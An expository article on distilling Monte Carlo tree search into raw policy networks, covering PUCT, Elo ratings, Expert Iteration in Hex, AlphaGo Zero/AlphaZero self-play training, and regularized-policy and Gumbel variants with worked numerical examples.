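# Distilling Monte Carlo tree search into raw policy networks

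## Tree search, policy networks and how strength is measured

Distilling Monte Carlo tree search into a policy network means training a neural network to predict, from a game position alone, the move that a search would choose after exploring possible continuations. After enough training, the network can play by itself, choosing each move with a single calculation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known program of this kind, DeepMind's AlphaZero. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, and it used search in both training and matches. Researchers have since switched the search off to measure how well such networks play alone.

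### Game trees

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and the branches end where the game ends. Depth is counted in plies, where one ply is a single move by one player. A program that could follow every branch to the end would not need to estimate how good a position is. It could work backwards from the finished games, assuming that the player to move at each position chooses the best result available to them. This procedure is called minimax.

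This is feasible for small games. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, puts the number of checkers positions at about 10^18, and in 2007 a team proved, after months of computing, that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Plaat's figure for Go is 10^170. Larger games are harder to search because the tree widens so fast. An average position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, according to estimates cited by Klein (2022) in *Neural Networks for Chess*. Four plies therefore give roughly 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go, and real games run far longer. Pruning branches that cannot affect the choice cut the count from 46,828 positions to 9,050 in one of Klein's test positions, but such savings are too small to make searching to the end of an ordinary game feasible.

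A program has to stop searching before the game ends and estimate how good the positions it has reached are. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough estimate. Go has no such shortcut, since a large group of stones is worth nothing if the opponent can capture it all. Klein cites this and the number of legal moves as the reasons the search methods of chess programs failed in Go.

### Policy and value networks

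A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. During training, a program feeds examples into the network, compares the outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. After training, the parameters no longer change, and the network turns an input into an output through a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. In the usual design, the network does the same amount of arithmetic for a difficult position as for an easy one.

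A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. A value network predicts the game's result from a position. AlphaZero uses one network for both outputs, and its value scale runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. In chess, its policy output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

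The network's move probabilities narrow the search to a few plausible moves, and its value estimates let the search stop long before the game is over. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero, which searches this way, examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish, and did not lose any of the hundred games in their match.

### One simulation, step by step

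Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree one position at a time. For every move in the tree, the program stores how often it has tried the move (the visit count), the average value of those tries, and the probability the policy network assigned to the move. A policy network's probabilities are called the prior when they guide a search.

Each simulation begins at the root with *selection*, in which the program uses a fixed rule to pick moves for both players until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. *Expansion* adds that position, with zero visits for each of its moves. For *evaluation*, the program runs the network once on the new position. The policy output supplies the priors for the moves there, and the value output estimates who is winning.

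Finally the program *passes the value back* up the path, adding one visit to every move along it and updating each average. In Klein's example, a move with an average of 0.4 over five visits receives a new value of 0.1, and the average falls to (0.4 × 5 + 0.1) / 6 = 0.35. The value changes sign at every turn on the way up because a good position for one player is bad for the other, as *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) explains.

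Monte Carlo tree search predates its use with neural networks. In 2006, programs evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it until the game ended and recording who won, which is why the method is called "Monte Carlo". AlphaZero replaced these random games with a value network, but the method kept its name.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games. After the simulations, the program chooses a move based on the visit counts at the root. In a match, it plays the most visited move. In training, it picks moves with probability proportional to their counts, and the policy network learns to predict those counts as fractions of the total. Plaat explains that the program plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average because a high average may rest on a few simulations, whereas a move collects many visits only if its average stays high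 over more simulations.

### The PUCT rule

Everything depends on how the selection step picks its moves. A search that always followed the best average so far would never discover that a neglected move was better, and one that spread its visits evenly would waste most of them. AlphaZero and its successors use a rule called PUCT, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees". *AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a program for several board games, gives it in its simplest form. At each position, the program takes the move *a* with the highest score:

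$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

- *Q(a)* is the average value that simulations through move *a* have returned so far.
- *P(a)* is the prior, the policy network's probability for the move.
- *N(a)* is the visit count of the move, and *N* that of the position in which the choice arises.
- *c* is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets against the averages.

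The second term is an exploration bonus. It starts out proportional to the prior, shrinks each time the search visits the move, and grows slowly when the search visits other moves. Early on, which move the search visits depends almost entirely on the prior, and later it depends mostly on the averages.

In AlphaZero, *c* rises slowly with the number of visits. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full formula for MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model of the game instead of receiving the rules. With the paper's settings, *c* starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 visits, so treating it as a constant makes little difference.

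In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the policy network gives the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1 for the player to move, every one through B returns 0.5, and every one through C returns −0.4. These values are fixed to keep the arithmetic short; in a real search they would shift as the tree deepened. The constant *c* is 1, unvisited moves have an average value of 0, and the network's evaluation of the root counts as the root's first visit, so *N* starts at 1.

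| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.22 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.24 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.26 | B | 2, 5, 0 |
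| 8 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.28 | A | 3, 5, 0 |

The network's prior for A was twice its prior for B. The first two simulations visit A, which lowers its bonus, so the third tries B. B's score then rises sharply because its average value is now 0.5 instead of 0. B leads by five visits to three after eight simulations and by twelve to four after sixteen, so the search has corrected the network's initial ranking of A over B.

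The search has not corrected everything. It first visits C at simulation 33, so C's real value has no effect before then. If C were a winning sacrifice, a search of eight or even thirty simulations would miss it, and a network trained on the resulting visit counts would learn to assign it almost no probability.

*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* treats unvisited moves as losses, giving them an average value of −1. Under that convention, with the other numbers unchanged, the search would choose A for the first seventeen simulations and first try B on the eighteenth. The program in that paper reduces this delay by using a larger constant, which starts at 2.5.

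### Elo ratings

Most of the experiments report playing strength in Elo, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. If one player leads by *D* points, the expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.76. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), lists the same figure for leads of 198 to 206 points. Silver and colleagues print the formula with the constant *e* instead of 10, which would give only 0.62 for a 200-point lead. This is probably a notation error, because the divisor of 400 goes with base 10.

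A draw counts as half a win, so an expected score of 76% over a hundred games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Top-level chess has many draws, which narrows the differences between ratings. Silver and colleagues caution that rating gaps therefore look smaller in chess than in shogi or Go.

Only the difference between two players' Elo ratings affects the predicted result, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. FIDE's regulations describe the scale as arbitrary. Each pool of players therefore needs an anchor to fix its numbers, and a rating depends on who else is in the pool.

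In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks and entered the largest on Lichess, a chess website. In fast games it earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the rating formula would predict that the network scores about 97% against itself. The paper gives three possible reasons for the gap but doesn't test them. First, humans tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and the network sometimes fails to make progress when it is winning. Second, most humans on the site rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart. Third, programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than humans do.

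Closed tournaments produce ratings on another scale. Ruoss and colleagues also played eleven programs against one another, 400 games per pair, and set the scale by assigning their largest network the 2299 it had earned against programs on Lichess, so that network's two ratings match by construction. Other entrants' ratings differed between the two pools. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, was rated 2858 in the tournament with its search on and 2620 against programs on Lichess. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a project that runs engines both in controlled matches and on Lichess, warns against comparing the two scales directly. A rating difference is evidence about relative strength only when both ratings come from the same pool.

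### Playing without the search

A raw network is a trained network that chooses moves without tree search. It normally plays the move with the highest probability in its policy output, which takes one evaluation.

One-ply value play uses the value network instead of the policy network. The program tries each legal move, evaluates the position that follows, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. In chess this takes about 35 evaluations per turn. Papers often call this method "searchless" too, although it looks one move ahead and uses the rules of the game to generate the positions it compares. In the closed tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's value output used in this way rated 215 points above its policy output. Their own strongest networks predict the value of a candidate move from the current position, so they also need one evaluation per legal move, but they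 never receive the resulting position.

Distillation means training a fast network to reproduce the outputs of a slower, stronger system. Ruoss and colleagues distilled Stockfish by training networks to predict its assessments of every legal move in about 530 million positions. At 50 milliseconds a move, the 15.3 billion assessments would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years.

The broader idea is amortization, which means doing computation once, in training, so that each later decision needs less of it, much as a printed table of logarithms saved its users from calculating them. Train-time compute is the computation used to train the network, including producing the games or assessments it learns from. Test-time compute is the computation used to choose moves after training. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate its training games and another 64 to train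 on them, but played its matches on four. Even so, at 80,000 positions a second, a one-minute search evaluates nearly five million positions to choose one chess move, while the raw network evaluates only one.

A network's ability to play well with that amount of computation has more than one possible explanation. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's policy network played Atari video games well on its own, and suggested that it "has learned to internalise the benefits of search". Strictly, this claims only that the network gets the benefits of search, and leaves open how it does so. Ruoss and colleagues go further and infer that a network can hold an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation, because nearly every chess game reaches positions absent from the training data and their networks therefore cannot be relying on memorised answers. Their premise rules out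 a lookup table, but a network could still be recognising features that usually accompany good moves, as strong human players often do at a glance, or representing a likely reply or two without weighing up alternatives.

In the three-move example, the search reached its five-to-three preference for B by visiting positions and averaging the results. A network trained on that outcome has to produce the same preference in a single pass, by any means its parameters allow. Does a network have to search in order to learn to give a search's answers?

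## Expert Iteration in Hex: a network learns to match its search

The idea of using simulation to strengthen a player and then training the player on the results goes back at least to the 1990s. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1997) added a simple search to backgammon programs that chose their moves without looking ahead. For each legal move, the original program played the game out many times with different dice, and the search chose the move with the best average result. This reduced how much the programs lost through mistakes, in some cases by a factor of five or more. They also proposed training the original program on the simulation results.

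*Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) applied this kind of training to seven video games. The tree search took seconds to choose an action, while the network trained to imitate it took about a ten-thousandth of a second. When both made 5% of their moves at random, the network scored well below the search in most games, with about 670 points against 2,354 in Space Invaders. Without random moves, the network came close to the search's scores in several games and passed them in Q\*bert, but this comparison favors the network because the search's scores still included random moves. The network also inherited a weakness of the search. In Seaquest, bringing six divers to the surface earns a large reward but takes longer than the search looked ahead, so neither the search nor the network pursued the divers.

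The Atari search could use the game's complete internal state, while the network saw only the last four screens. In a board game, the search and the network have the same information. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to connect the left and right edges. Hex has no draws. They used a 9×9 board.

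### The expert and the apprentice

Anthony, Tian and Barber called their method Expert Iteration. The *expert* is a tree search, and the *apprentice* is a policy network that learns to imitate it. In their blog post *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow*, they compare the expert to a chess player with plenty of time and the apprentice to one playing blitz. The algorithm runs as follows:

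1. Create an apprentice, which is at first an untrained network.
2. Build an expert. In Hex, the first expert was a plain Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations a move. It contained no network and judged new positions by playing the game out.
3. Collect positions from games that the apprentice plays against itself.
4. Run the expert on each of these positions and record its answer as the training target.
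5. Train the apprentice to predict the targets from the positions alone.
6. Build a new expert by using the apprentice to guide the tree search, and repeat from step 3.

The apprentice's games supply only the positions. The moves it learns come from the expert.

This division of labour deals with a known problem in imitation. A network trained only on positions from the expert's games will make mistakes that the expert would not, and each mistake can lead to positions unlike any in its training data, where it is likely to make more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) report in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in the worst case, a learner that errs with probability *ε* on the expert's positions can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps. For an example they cite, in which each prediction depends on the one before, their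 formula gives about nine mistakes over 50 steps at an error rate of 1%, whereas independent errors would give half a mistake on average.

Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner plays, the expert supplies the right move for every position the learner reaches, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. The expected cost then grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*², provided the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. Guo and colleagues tried a version of DAgger on their Atari games. It raised the average score from 175 to 215 in Breakout and from 2,273 to 2,701 in Seaquest, but made little difference in three of the seven games.

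In Hex, Anthony, Tian and Barber took their first 100,000 positions from games played by tree search, and later batches from the apprentice's games. They used only one position from each game, because positions from the same game are similar, so each additional one adds less information.

### Two targets: the chosen move and the visit counts

Anthony, Tian and Barber compared two ways of turning the search's visit counts into a training target. The first uses only the most visited move, *a*\*. If π(*a*) is the probability that the network gives to move *a*, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

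$$L_{\text{chosen}} = -\log \pi(a^*)$$

The second uses the whole distribution of visits, where *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to move *a* and *N* is the total:

$$L_{\text{visits}} = -\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{N} \log \pi(a)$$

The first loss is lowest when the network gives the chosen move a probability of 1, and the second is lowest when the probability it gives each move equals that move's fraction of the visits.

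The two losses penalize mistakes differently. Suppose two moves, X and Y, are worth considering in each of two positions. The search gives X 55% of its visits and Y 45% in the first position, and X 95% and Y 5% in the second. In both positions, the network gives X a probability of 0.4 and Y 0.6, so it would play Y, the wrong move. The table shows how far each loss is above its minimum, using natural logarithms.

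| Search's visits to X and Y | Excess loss, chosen-move target | Excess loss, visit-count target |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, 45% | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 95%, 5% | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The chosen-move loss is the same in both positions, although the search rated the moves nearly equal in the first and clearly different in the second. The visit-count loss is about fifteen times as large in the second position. Since a network cannot get every position right, the visit-count target gives priority to positions where one move is clearly better.

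Anthony, Tian and Barber trained one network on each target. They report top-1 errors, meaning how often a network's most probable move differed from the search's, of 47.0% for the chosen-move network and 47.7% for the visit-count network. These figures are probably accuracies mislabeled as errors, because the paper also gives top-3 "errors" of 65.4% and 65.7%, and a top-3 error rate cannot be higher than the top-1 rate. Either way, both networks agreed with the search in roughly half the positions, and their rates differed by less than one percentage point.

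Yet the visit-count network was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57% against the other network. Anthony, Tian and Barber attribute this to the difference in the table, where the two networks made about equally many mistakes but the visit-count network's were less serious. The visit-count network may also have learned more from each position, because visit counts include information about every move the search considered. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

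A NIPS 2017 reviewer raised a different possibility, that one target might produce a network that spread its probabilities more widely than the other. If the networks sampled moves from those probabilities, the more spread-out one would play more weak moves. The final paper rules this out, since both networks always played their most probable move.

Visit counts are an imperfect target because some visits reflect exploration rather than the quality of the move. In the previous section's three-move example, the search spent its first two simulations on the weaker move A only because the network's prior favoured it. For this reason, *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (2019) proposes training the policy on the search's value estimates. But values are not always the better target. When Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict each action's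 value, it scored less than half as much in Seaquest as a network trained on the chosen action, though slightly more in Q\*bert.

### The network catches up, and the search pulls ahead

Anthony, Tian and Barber continued training the visit-count network, using DAgger to add three more batches of 100,000 positions to its training data. This made the network 120 Elo points stronger. It then won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from.

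A score of 87 out of 162 is about 54%, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, so the result is consistent with the two players being equal. The score may also understate any difference in strength. The 162 games amount to two for each of the board's 81 cells, which suggests that the players played from every possible first move twice, once with each colour. *Policy Gradient Search*, a later paper on Hex by Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), uses this scheme for its matches and warns that it compresses such differences. Many first moves nearly decide the game, so each player wins once from those openings, which pulls the total towards 50%.

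Even so, a network using one evaluation per move played about as well as a search using 10,000 simulations. Most of the computation was done during training instead, where labelling 400,000 positions at 10,000 simulations each took about four billion simulations. The network did not need to reproduce the search's moves exactly. The ratings imply that the first visit-count network should have scored nearly 40% against the search, although it chose a different move in about half of all positions, so many of those differences must have been harmless.

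The next step was to put the network back into the search. Anthony, Tian and Barber added a term to the score by which the plain search selects moves:

$$\text{score}(a) = \text{UCT}(a) + w \cdot \frac{\pi(a)}{N(a) + 1}$$

Here UCT(*a*) is the plain search's score for the move, and *w* is a constant that sets the network's influence. Like the exploration bonus in PUCT, the added term matters most early in the search. With the same number of simulations, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search.

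The NIPS reviewer objected that equal numbers of simulations do not take equal time, since running a network slows each simulation. But extra time would have helped the plain search only a little. With twice as many simulations, it scored 56% against its original version, a gain of about 42 Elo points, whereas a score of 97% corresponds to about 600. If every doubling helped as much as the first, the plain search would need more than fourteen to make up the difference.

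The raw network was about as strong as the plain search, so a network can match a fixed search, at least one this basic. The two together were far stronger than either alone, because the network had learned from hundreds of thousands of positions which moves tend to be good, and the search could check those moves in the current position. In Expert Iteration, the search also improves, because each improvement in the apprentice produces a stronger expert, whose moves the apprentice has yet to learn. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, uses the same cycle.

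*Policy Gradient Search* measures the remaining gap at three points in a training run on the same size of board, comparing the raw network with a tree search that used the network and ran 800 simulations a move. The search was 481 Elo points stronger early in training, 244 halfway through and 171 at the end. Each comparison has its own Elo scale, so the numbers are only rough evidence that the gap narrowed. They are better evidence that it never closed, because even a 171-point lead gives the search an expected score of about 73%. On a 13×13 board, search added 269 points to a different network at the end of its training.

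### Learning without search, and searching without a tree

A network can also improve by playing against itself without any search. The usual method at the time was REINFORCE, which makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less. DeepMind had used it to train a policy network for AlphaGo, its 2016 Go program. Anthony, Tian and Barber ran REINFORCE and Expert Iteration from the same starting point, the network that had matched the plain search. They compared the raw networks, so neither benefited from search during play. Expert Iteration produced stronger networks in less training time, and its results varied little from run to run. It did even better when it kept expert moves from earlier iterations instead of discarding them.

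They give two reasons in their blog post. The first is that imitation is generally easier than reinforcement learning. The second is that a move that wins in self-play has beaten only the current network, and may fail against a reply that network would not find. A tree search tries many replies before it settles on a move, so the apprentice learns moves that hold up against a wider range of opponents. With a value network added, the final search player won 75% of its games against MoHex, which had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, and training had not yet levelled off.

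The expert can also search without building a tree. In Policy Gradient Search, the method the 2019 paper is named after, the program makes a temporary copy of the policy network at the start of each game. It simulates lines of play by sampling moves from the copy, and a value network evaluates the position at the end of each line. After each evaluation, the program uses REINFORCE to make the moves in that line more probable if the result was good and less probable if it was bad. These updates store in the copy's parameters what a tree search would record as visit counts and averages.

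With 800 simulations a move, this method was on average about 65 Elo points stronger than simulations from a fixed policy and about 20 points weaker than Monte Carlo tree search. A player that used it in both training and play beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273. The method uses no tree, but it still simulates hundreds of continuations before each move, so it is a form of search rather than a raw network.

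Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues also used all three methods as experts in Expert Iteration and compared the resulting raw networks. Tree search produced the strongest networks, Policy Gradient Search the next strongest and the unchanging policy the weakest. The differences grew during training because a better expert trains a better apprentice, which improves the next expert.

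## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: a network trained on its own search

In Expert Iteration, the first teacher was a conventional tree search that worked without a network. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of the same year, learned only from its own search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave a network random parameters, used it to guide a search, trained it on the results, and repeated the cycle for three days. The program then won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaZero applies nearly the same loop to Go, chess and shogi.

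### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero's network receives the current board, the seven positions before it and the colour to move. It returns a value and a probability for each of 362 moves, one for every point on the 19×19 board and one for passing. The program plays both sides of each training game and runs 1,600 simulations before every move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.

If the program always played the most visited move, its games would be much alike, and moves that the network wrongly dismissed would never get a trial. The program therefore mixes noise into the prior at the root before each search:

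$$P'(a) = 0.75\,P(a) + 0.25\,\eta(a)$$

Here *η* is a set of probabilities drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the weight on about a dozen moves. If the network gives a move 0.1% and the noise gives it 10%, the search starts with a prior of about 2.6%. AlphaZero adjusts the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

After the search, a second random element decides which move the program plays. It picks move *a* with a probability proportional to

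$$N(a)^{1/\tau}$$

where *τ* is called the temperature. Suppose three moves have 50, 30 and 20 visits. At a temperature of 1, the program plays the first with a probability of 50%. At 0.5 the figure is 66%, and as the temperature approaches 0 it approaches 100%. AlphaGo Zero uses a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of a game, to vary the openings, and a temperature close to 0 afterwards.

For every position in the game, the program stores the position, the search's move probabilities and the final result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. It resigns hopeless games to save time, but plays a tenth of its games to the end to check that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned. Read literally, the paper applies the temperature to the stored probabilities too, so after move 30 the target would be a single move. But in *Accelerating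 Self-Play Learning in Go*, which describes the open-source program KataGo, Wu (2020) says that AlphaZero and its successors train on the distribution of visits.

Meanwhile, other machines train the network on batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, both with search. It takes over self-play only if it wins more than 55% of these games. AlphaZero drops this test and always generates games with the latest parameters, as Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaZero paper.

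The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. If a game lasts 200 moves on average, that comes to about 1.6 trillion simulations, roughly 400 times as many as Anthony, Tian and Barber used to label their Hex positions.

### The loss

Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce one number:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \hat\pi(a)\log P(a) \;+\; 10^{-4}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the network's value output *v* with the game's result. For a prediction of 0.2, the term is 0.64 if the player to move won and 1.44 if that player lost. Because both sides used search in every stored game, the value output learns to predict the winner between two searching players rather than two raw networks.

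The second term is the visit-count loss from the Hex experiments, with $\hat\pi(a)$ as the search's probability for a move and *P*(*a*) as the network's. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant. It discourages large parameters, which helps keep the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

Both outputs come from one network and share all but its last few layers. AlphaGo Zero was also tested with two separate networks. Sharing layers made the move predictions slightly less accurate but raised the strength of the searching program by about 600 Elo points, partly because one network is faster to run than two.

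If the target were the network's own output, the policy term would already be at its minimum and the network would learn nothing from it. The policy therefore improves only through the difference between the prior that goes into a search and the visit counts that come out. The search also provides a separate training target for every move. The notes to a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with the researcher Eric Jang contrast this with simpler reinforcement learning, which has to determine from the final result alone which of many decisions deserve credit.

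The targets were also better than human moves. DeepMind trained a network of the same design on moves from human games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

### What the visit counts approximate

The designers of AlphaGo Zero called the search a "policy improvement operator" because they had observed that its probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network's. Three years later, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical account in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* by examining what the visit counts converge to.

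They start from the PUCT rule, which sends each simulation to the move with the highest sum of average value and exploration bonus. Let *m* be the number of legal moves and *N* the number of simulations so far, and count one extra visit for every move to avoid dividing by zero. A move's share of the visits is then

$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1 + N(a)}{m + N}$$

and the PUCT score becomes

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + \lambda\,\frac{P(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}, \qquad \lambda = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{m + N}$$

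This equivalent notation shows that the bonus is large when a move's share of the visits is small relative to its prior. The search keeps visiting the move with the highest score, which raises that move's share and lowers its score towards the others. The search would be in balance if all the scores were equal.

That balance is the solution to an optimization problem. Among all ways *y* of distributing probability over the moves, it is the one that maximizes

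$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected value of a move picked according to *y*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *y* is from the prior. It is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as *y* reduces to zero the probability of a move that had some under the prior. The search therefore favors good moves but penalizes departures from the prior, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

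Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation. The rate at which the objective grows with *y*(*a*) is *Q*(*a*) + *λP*(*a*)/*y*(*a*), which is the PUCT score with *y* in place of the visit shares. If one move had a higher score than another, shifting a little probability towards it would improve the objective. At the maximum, no such shift can help, so all the scores must equal some common number *α*. Solving for the probabilities gives

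$$\bar\pi(a) = \lambda\,\frac{P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where *α* takes whatever value makes them sum to 1.

A search can only add whole visits, so its visit shares follow this solution in steps. If the values and *λ* stayed fixed, every share would end up within (*m* − 1)/(*m* + *N*) of the solution. This limit is about 4 percentage points for a chess position with 35 moves and 800 simulations. For an empty Go board with 1,600 simulations it is 18 points, which is a loose guarantee. In a real search the values also change as the tree deepens, so the solution changes while the visits follow it.

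### A worked example

A position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search values A and B at 0.5 and C at 0.7, so the network's least favoured move is the best. With 100 simulations and *c* = 1.25,

$$\lambda = 1.25 \times \frac{10}{103} \approx 0.121$$

The probabilities sum to 1 when *α* is about 0.724. C then gets 0.121 × 0.1 / (0.724 − 0.7), or about 51%. A and B get 33% and 16%, still in a two-to-one ratio because the search gave them equal values.

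Suppose the network learns these probabilities exactly, and the program searches the position again with the new prior and the same values. The table shows three rounds of this process.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.52 |
| After one round | 33% | 16% | 51% | 0.60 |
| After two rounds | 14% | 7% | 79% | 0.66 |
| After three rounds | 6% | 3% | 92% | 0.68 |

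Frankston and Howard use a slightly simpler penalty weight, *c*/√*N*, which gives C exactly 50% after one round and 78% after two.

The search treated C as certainly better from the start, yet gave it only half the probability. The penalty holds C's probability down, but it shrinks as the number of simulations grows. The first-round solution would give C 21% with 10 simulations and 86% with 1,600. Some penalty is useful because real search values are estimates, and a move that looks better by 0.2 after a few visits may be worse.

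### When the search stops changing the policy

Repeating the rounds takes C's probability towards 100%. The process ends at a fixed point, where the solution equals the prior. Setting $\bar\pi(a) = P(a)$ in the formula requires *α* − *Q*(*a*) = *λ* for every move with nonzero probability, so all those moves must have the same search value. This holds if the policy puts all its probability on one move or divides it among moves with equal search values. Wu points out a converse property of PUCT, that if all values are equal, the visits are roughly proportional to the prior. Informal tests with KataGo suggest that this property matters for training to stabilize.

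A network can reach a fixed point without playing perfectly. If the policy in the example were two thirds A, one third B and nothing on C, the search would compare only A and B, worth 0.5 each, and return the same policy, although C is worth 0.7. The formula multiplies by the prior, so a move with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever its value.

A real network never gives a legal move a probability of exactly zero, but a very low probability can have the same effect. Suppose C has a prior of 1%, and A and B divide the rest as before. With 100 simulations, the exact solution would give C 41% if C's value were known. But the search must visit C to estimate its value, and if unvisited moves count as 0, the first visit comes after about 1,800 simulations, more than the 1,600 AlphaGo Zero used. Root noise is meant for such cases, because a random increase in C's prior makes the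 first visit happen sooner.

The values can be wrong as well. They come from the network's own value output at positions a few moves ahead. If that output misjudges a type of position, the search may rate a losing move and a winning one equally. More rounds of training on the same searches would not reveal the error. The results of finished games correct the value output over time, but only for the kinds of positions that self-play reaches.

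### Training on small searches

The mathematics describes visit counts well when the search runs many simulations for each legal move. With few simulations per move, the counts can be a poor training target even when the search's values are correct. In the worked example, a search of 31 simulations would never visit C, the best move, so its visit counts would train the network to avoid it.

Grill and colleagues identified two further problems with visit counts. When a search finds a strong move late, it may need many more simulations before the counts reflect it. The counts are also coarse, since five simulations can only give shares in steps of 20%. They proposed computing $\bar\pi$ directly from the search's values and using it instead of the visit counts to choose moves, guide the search and train the network. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, their version clearly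 outperformed a scaled-down MuZero when both used 5 simulations a move. Most of the gain came from the better training target. With 50 simulations, changing only the target made no noticeable difference, which fits the theory, because the visit shares are close to $\bar\pi$ by then.

The exact solution still needs a value for moves that the search never tried. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which search makes a policy worse. Three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from the prior scores 0.2 on average, but using two simulations to examine the two most probable moves and then playing the better one always scores 0. Adding noise to the prior does not guarantee an improvement either, because it can worsen a policy that was already right.

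Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, selects moves at the root in a different way:

1. For each legal move, draw a random number *g*(*a*) from the Gumbel distribution and add it to log *P*(*a*). The move with the highest sum is a random draw from the policy, and the moves with the *k* highest sums are *k* draws without repeats.
2. Divide the simulations among these moves by a method called Sequential Halving. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, there are four phases of 50 simulations. Each phase gives the remaining moves equal numbers of visits and then discards the worse half, so the moves get about 3 visits each in the first phase and 25 in the last.
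3. Play the remaining move with the highest *g*(*a*) + log *P*(*a*) + *σ*(*Q*(*a*)), where *σ* is an increasing function of the value.

This works because the sample always includes the move with the highest sum in step 1, which is the move the raw policy would have played with the same random numbers. Any other move starts with a lower sum, so it can overtake this one in step 3 only if it has a higher value. If the values are correct, the chosen move is therefore never worse than the raw policy's, whatever the random numbers. In the example, the two sampled moves include the good move 49% of the time, and the program then almost always plays it, so the average score rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

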